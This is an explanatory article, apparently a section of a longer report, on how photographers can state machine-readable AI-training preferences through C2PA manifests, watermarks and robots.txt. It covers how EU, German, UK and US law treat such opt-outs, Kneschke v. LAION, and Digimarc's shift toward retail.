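A watermark can identify a photographer without showing whether she objects to AI training. For that she needs a training preference, a machine-readable statement of whether developers may train AI models on her work. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), a draft add-on to the C2PA standard, lets her put one in a signed manifest. It covers four uses:

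- Data mining: extracting text or data from the work to look for patterns, which includes reading any words in a picture.
- AI inference: giving the work to a finished model as input, for instance by asking a chatbot to describe a photograph.
- Generative training: training a model that can produce new works.
- Other training: training a model that can't, such as one that sorts pictures or picks out objects in them.

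For each use she can enter "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained", or leave the entry out. "Constrained" means she has conditions, which she can link to or write in a free-text field. A developer with no further information has to treat "constrained" as a refusal. The free text is the weak part, because software can't reliably act on it. The draft's own example, a joke, permits data mining only "on days whose names end in 'y'", and a crawler would have to work out that this means every day.

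C2PA's own standard once had an assertion like this, with labels that began "c2pa.". The working group is a separate body, so it had to change the prefix to "cawg.", and software that looks only for the old labels will miss preferences that use the new ones. The change also confused EU regulators, who asked about "C2PA TDM Assertions" (TDM is text and data mining) in a consultation. C2PA (2026) replied on 22 January that its standard contains no such assertion and that the subject is out of scope, although other groups may add their own. An AI company can therefore truthfully say that it supports C2PA even if it never looks for training preferences.

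Digimarc does not describe Validate as writing this assertion. The watermark has no documented field for a training preference, and the manifest it leads to may or may not contain one. A photographer who wants to state a preference probably has to add it to the manifest with other software. A developer will then see it only if they open or recover the manifest and read that entry.

### One picture on two websites

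The older way to refuse AI training is robots.txt, a text file that covers a whole website. In it, the site's operator lists the pages that crawlers should stay away from. A crawler can read the file for free before downloading anything else, but the file can't stop a crawler that ignores it.

Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her own site, where robots.txt disallows AI crawlers. A travel blog copies the picture without asking, and the blog's robots.txt allows all crawlers. A crawler that follows robots.txt will skip her site and download the blog's copy. She has much the same problem if she posts the picture on a social network, because only the network can edit its robots.txt. A preference stored in a watermark goes with every copy of the picture, but it helps only if the watermark survives and somebody reads it.

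Following robots.txt takes developers less work than checking for watermarks. To find the few pictures with a watermark, developers have to download all of them and run every watermark company's detector on each.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes a study of another option, a registry in which owners would record their refusals next to a fingerprint of each work. The registry could identify the blog's copy even if nobody had watermarked the picture. Developers would still have to check every picture against the registry, but owners wouldn't need to pay for a watermark.

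### Adobe's free app

Adobe released its Content Authenticity app, the closest rival to Validate for an individual creator, as a free public beta in April 2025. A photographer can sign a batch of pictures with her verified name and tick a box asking AI companies not to train generative models on them. The app writes that preference into the manifest and adds an invisible watermark and a fingerprint for recovering it.

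Validate is a paid service with features that Adobe's free beta app lacked, notably transaction IDs for tracing leaks. But Adobe's app is better for someone who mainly wants to refuse AI training, because it records the refusal.

Adobe still needs AI developers to check for the preference. When it announced the app in October 2024, it named one company that had committed to recognising the preference, Spawning, whose business was collecting opt-outs. Adobe said it was trying to persuade the rest of the industry to do the same.

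### The EU opt-out

Training preferences have their clearest legal force in the European Union. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for works online. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and obeying these reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

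The main test case for what counts as a reservation is *Kneschke v. LAION*. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit that published links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures. In late 2021, LAION had downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a picture agency's site so that software could check whether the caption matched. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

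Hamburg's regional court dismissed Kneschke's suit in September 2024 under an exception for scientific research. It suggested in passing that a sentence in ordinary language might be machine-readable, since AI can understand one. But the appeal court, which ruled against him on 10 December 2025, found he had not shown that the agency's sentence was machine-readable in 2021, according to the Federal Court of Justice's summary. The picture agencies' association, CEPIC, published that summary in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The law firm Garrigues describes the appeal court's test as whether automated systems can reliably locate, interpret and apply a reservation, a test the same sentence might pass today.

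The appeal court also accepted LAION's research defence. German law does not let owners opt out of the research exception, so even a watermark that every crawler could read would not have defeated that defence. But LAION's dataset contains only links to the photographs, so a commercial developer who uses it has to download them again. For those copies the developer needs the ordinary exception, which owners can opt out of.

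Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reported that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, treated the download as a reproduction and left open whether an exception justified it. He also said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date.

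The Court of Justice of the EU has its first generative AI case, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. On 3 November Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges that the text and data mining exception generally covers the training of language models. His opinion is not binding, and he thought the judges should decline to answer the training questions because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), does not address what makes an opt-out valid.

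A Munich court had read the exception more narrowly. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the court held that the exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training itself. If higher courts agree, developers will need permission for copying during training even if the owner has not marked the work, unless another exception applies.

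Technical barriers can also do more for an owner than a preference, because the exception covers only works the developer can lawfully access. Munich judges ruled against the music generator Suno partly because it bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A watermark doesn't offer this protection because it doesn't restrict access.

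### Whether a hidden mark is machine-readable

No court appears to have decided whether a watermark can be a valid reservation. A Validate mark is machine-readable in the literal sense, but the Hamburg test is harder to meet because a crawler without Digimarc's detector cannot find or interpret the mark.

Digimarc could answer that a duty to use state-of-the-art technologies requires developers to obtain good tools, even ones they have to license. That argument is reasonable if the detector is free and easy to add to a crawler. It is much weaker if every watermark company can make developers buy its software by selling marks to photographers. *Generative AI and copyright*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, proposes among other conditions that an official opt-out standard be freely available and that its workings be publicly documented. A closed detector would have trouble meeting the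 documentation condition even if Digimarc gave it away.

Article 4(3) requires an express reservation, but a bare Validate mark only labels the picture "copy protected" and "restricted". That probably isn't enough, because the exception exists to permit copying of protected works. The owner has a better case if the mark leads to a manifest with "notAllowed" beside data mining and generative training. If she refuses only generative training, a court would have to decide whether she can reserve part of what the directive treats as one activity.

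### The Commission's unfinished list

The Commission could settle much of this for the large developers. Those that have signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to use crawlers that respect robots.txt. They have also promised to follow other appropriate protocols, but only if a standards organisation has adopted them or an EU process has identified them.

That process began with a consultation on how practical and widely used the existing opt-outs are. It closed on 23 January 2026, after a two-week extension recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* lists the next steps as workshops and then a published list of generally agreed protocols, which the Commission would review at least every two years.

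CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented field, in which C2PA and the picture industry's IPTC PLUS each have their own vocabulary for refusing AI training, alongside schemes designed specifically for the EU opt-out.

After a workshop on 2 June, CEPIC asked the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, the caption and rights fields that picture agencies already fill in. Any program can read these fields for free if they are still in the file. The Commission does not appear to have published its list by early December 2026, so signatories have made no specific promise to look for Digimarc's mark.

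### The United States and Britain

No US statute requires developers to obey a training preference, though Section 1202 may prohibit removing one. If the courts find that training is fair use, an owner's refusal will not bind a developer. The owner can still use a recorded refusal as evidence that the developer knew of the objection.

British law has an exception for non-commercial research but no general one for commercial text and data mining, so a developer who copies pictures in Britain for commercial training normally needs a licence, whether or not they are marked. In December 2024 the government favoured a new exception with an EU-style opt-out, according to Pinsent Masons. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* lists three alternatives: leaving the law unchanged, strengthening copyright, or creating a broad exception with no opt-out. British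 law also has limited reach over models trained abroad, which was one of Getty's difficulties in its London case against Stability AI.

### Opt-in or opt-out

Many creators want developers to ask first, as copyright law normally requires. An opt-out instead treats silence as permission and leaves photographers to mark every picture. They can't mark copies that are already online or withdraw a photograph from a model that has finished training on it. Opt-outs also raise a problem under the Berne Convention, which forbids countries from making foreign authors' rights depend on formalities. The European Commission says that any opt-out registry must not circumvent that ban.

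Developers answer that nobody can ask permission from the owners of billions of pictures, most of which don't name their owner. They argue that an opt-in rule would limit training to large agencies' catalogues, which only the richest companies could afford, while an opt-out still protects people who care enough to use it. In the United States, they also argue that fair use makes permission unnecessary.

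Creators reply that failing to find an owner isn't the same as getting permission, and that collecting societies already license work for thousands of members at once. Developers can rightly point out that no society represents everyone who has posted a photograph, but that doesn't justify ignoring the people they can identify. A working watermark weakens the developers' practical argument for the pictures that carry it, because they can use its number to find someone to ask.

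The opt-out compromise is fair to creators only if they can refuse easily and developers respect their refusals. Adobe's app has made refusing easy for anyone with a small portfolio, but it is much harder to establish that developers respect those refusals.

### Whether developers look

There is no public evidence that any AI developer checks pictures for Digimarc's marks before training. Digimarc named no such developer when it launched the detector. A developer might be checking without saying so, and owners have little means of knowing. The training-data summaries required by the AI Act include crawlers' names and the most heavily scraped domains, but not individual pictures, so the photographer could not tell from one whether a developer had skipped her lighthouse picture.

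Several developers use C2PA on their own output. OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to pictures that its models generate. This helps viewers recognise AI-generated images, but a company can do it without reading the manifests on other people's photographs. If developers start scanning manifests to keep generated pictures out of their training data, the same program could read training preferences with little extra work. It would still need Digimarc's detector for pictures that had lost their manifests.

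Output labelling has a commercial advantage over copyright marking because the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so they have to buy or build a tool that does this. No law requires them to buy a detector for Digimarc's copyright marks. By September 2026 Digimarc was focusing its marketing on the EU's labelling rules.

### Digimarc turns to retail

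Digimarc also changed its chief executive in 2026. Riley McCormack still held the job on 12 May, when Digimarc (2026) reported its first-quarter results. By 13 August his successor, Paul Carreiro, was presenting the second-quarter results under the heading "Narrowing our Aperture to Accelerate". Carreiro cited early progress in retail and consumer packaged goods, and the central banks that have used Digimarc's technology for more than 25 years, but did not mention photographers.

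Digimarc's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscription fees from its commercial contracts, fell from $15.9 million at the end of June 2025 to $11.6 million a year later. Digimarc (2026) attributed the fall mainly to two contracts. One, worth $3.1 million a year, expired in October 2025, and the other shrank by $2.6 million in June 2026. New business and growth in other contracts offset $1.5 million of the loss. Digimarc did not name the customers or give a figure for Validate, so the totals do not show whether the copyright service was growing or shrinking.

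Digimarc had $8.8 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, down from $28.7 million at the end of 2024 (Digimarc, 2025). It had cut its spending sharply, using $1.0 million of cash in the second quarter of 2026 compared with $5.0 million a year earlier. These figures matter to Validate's subscribers because their marks still depend on Digimarc's records.
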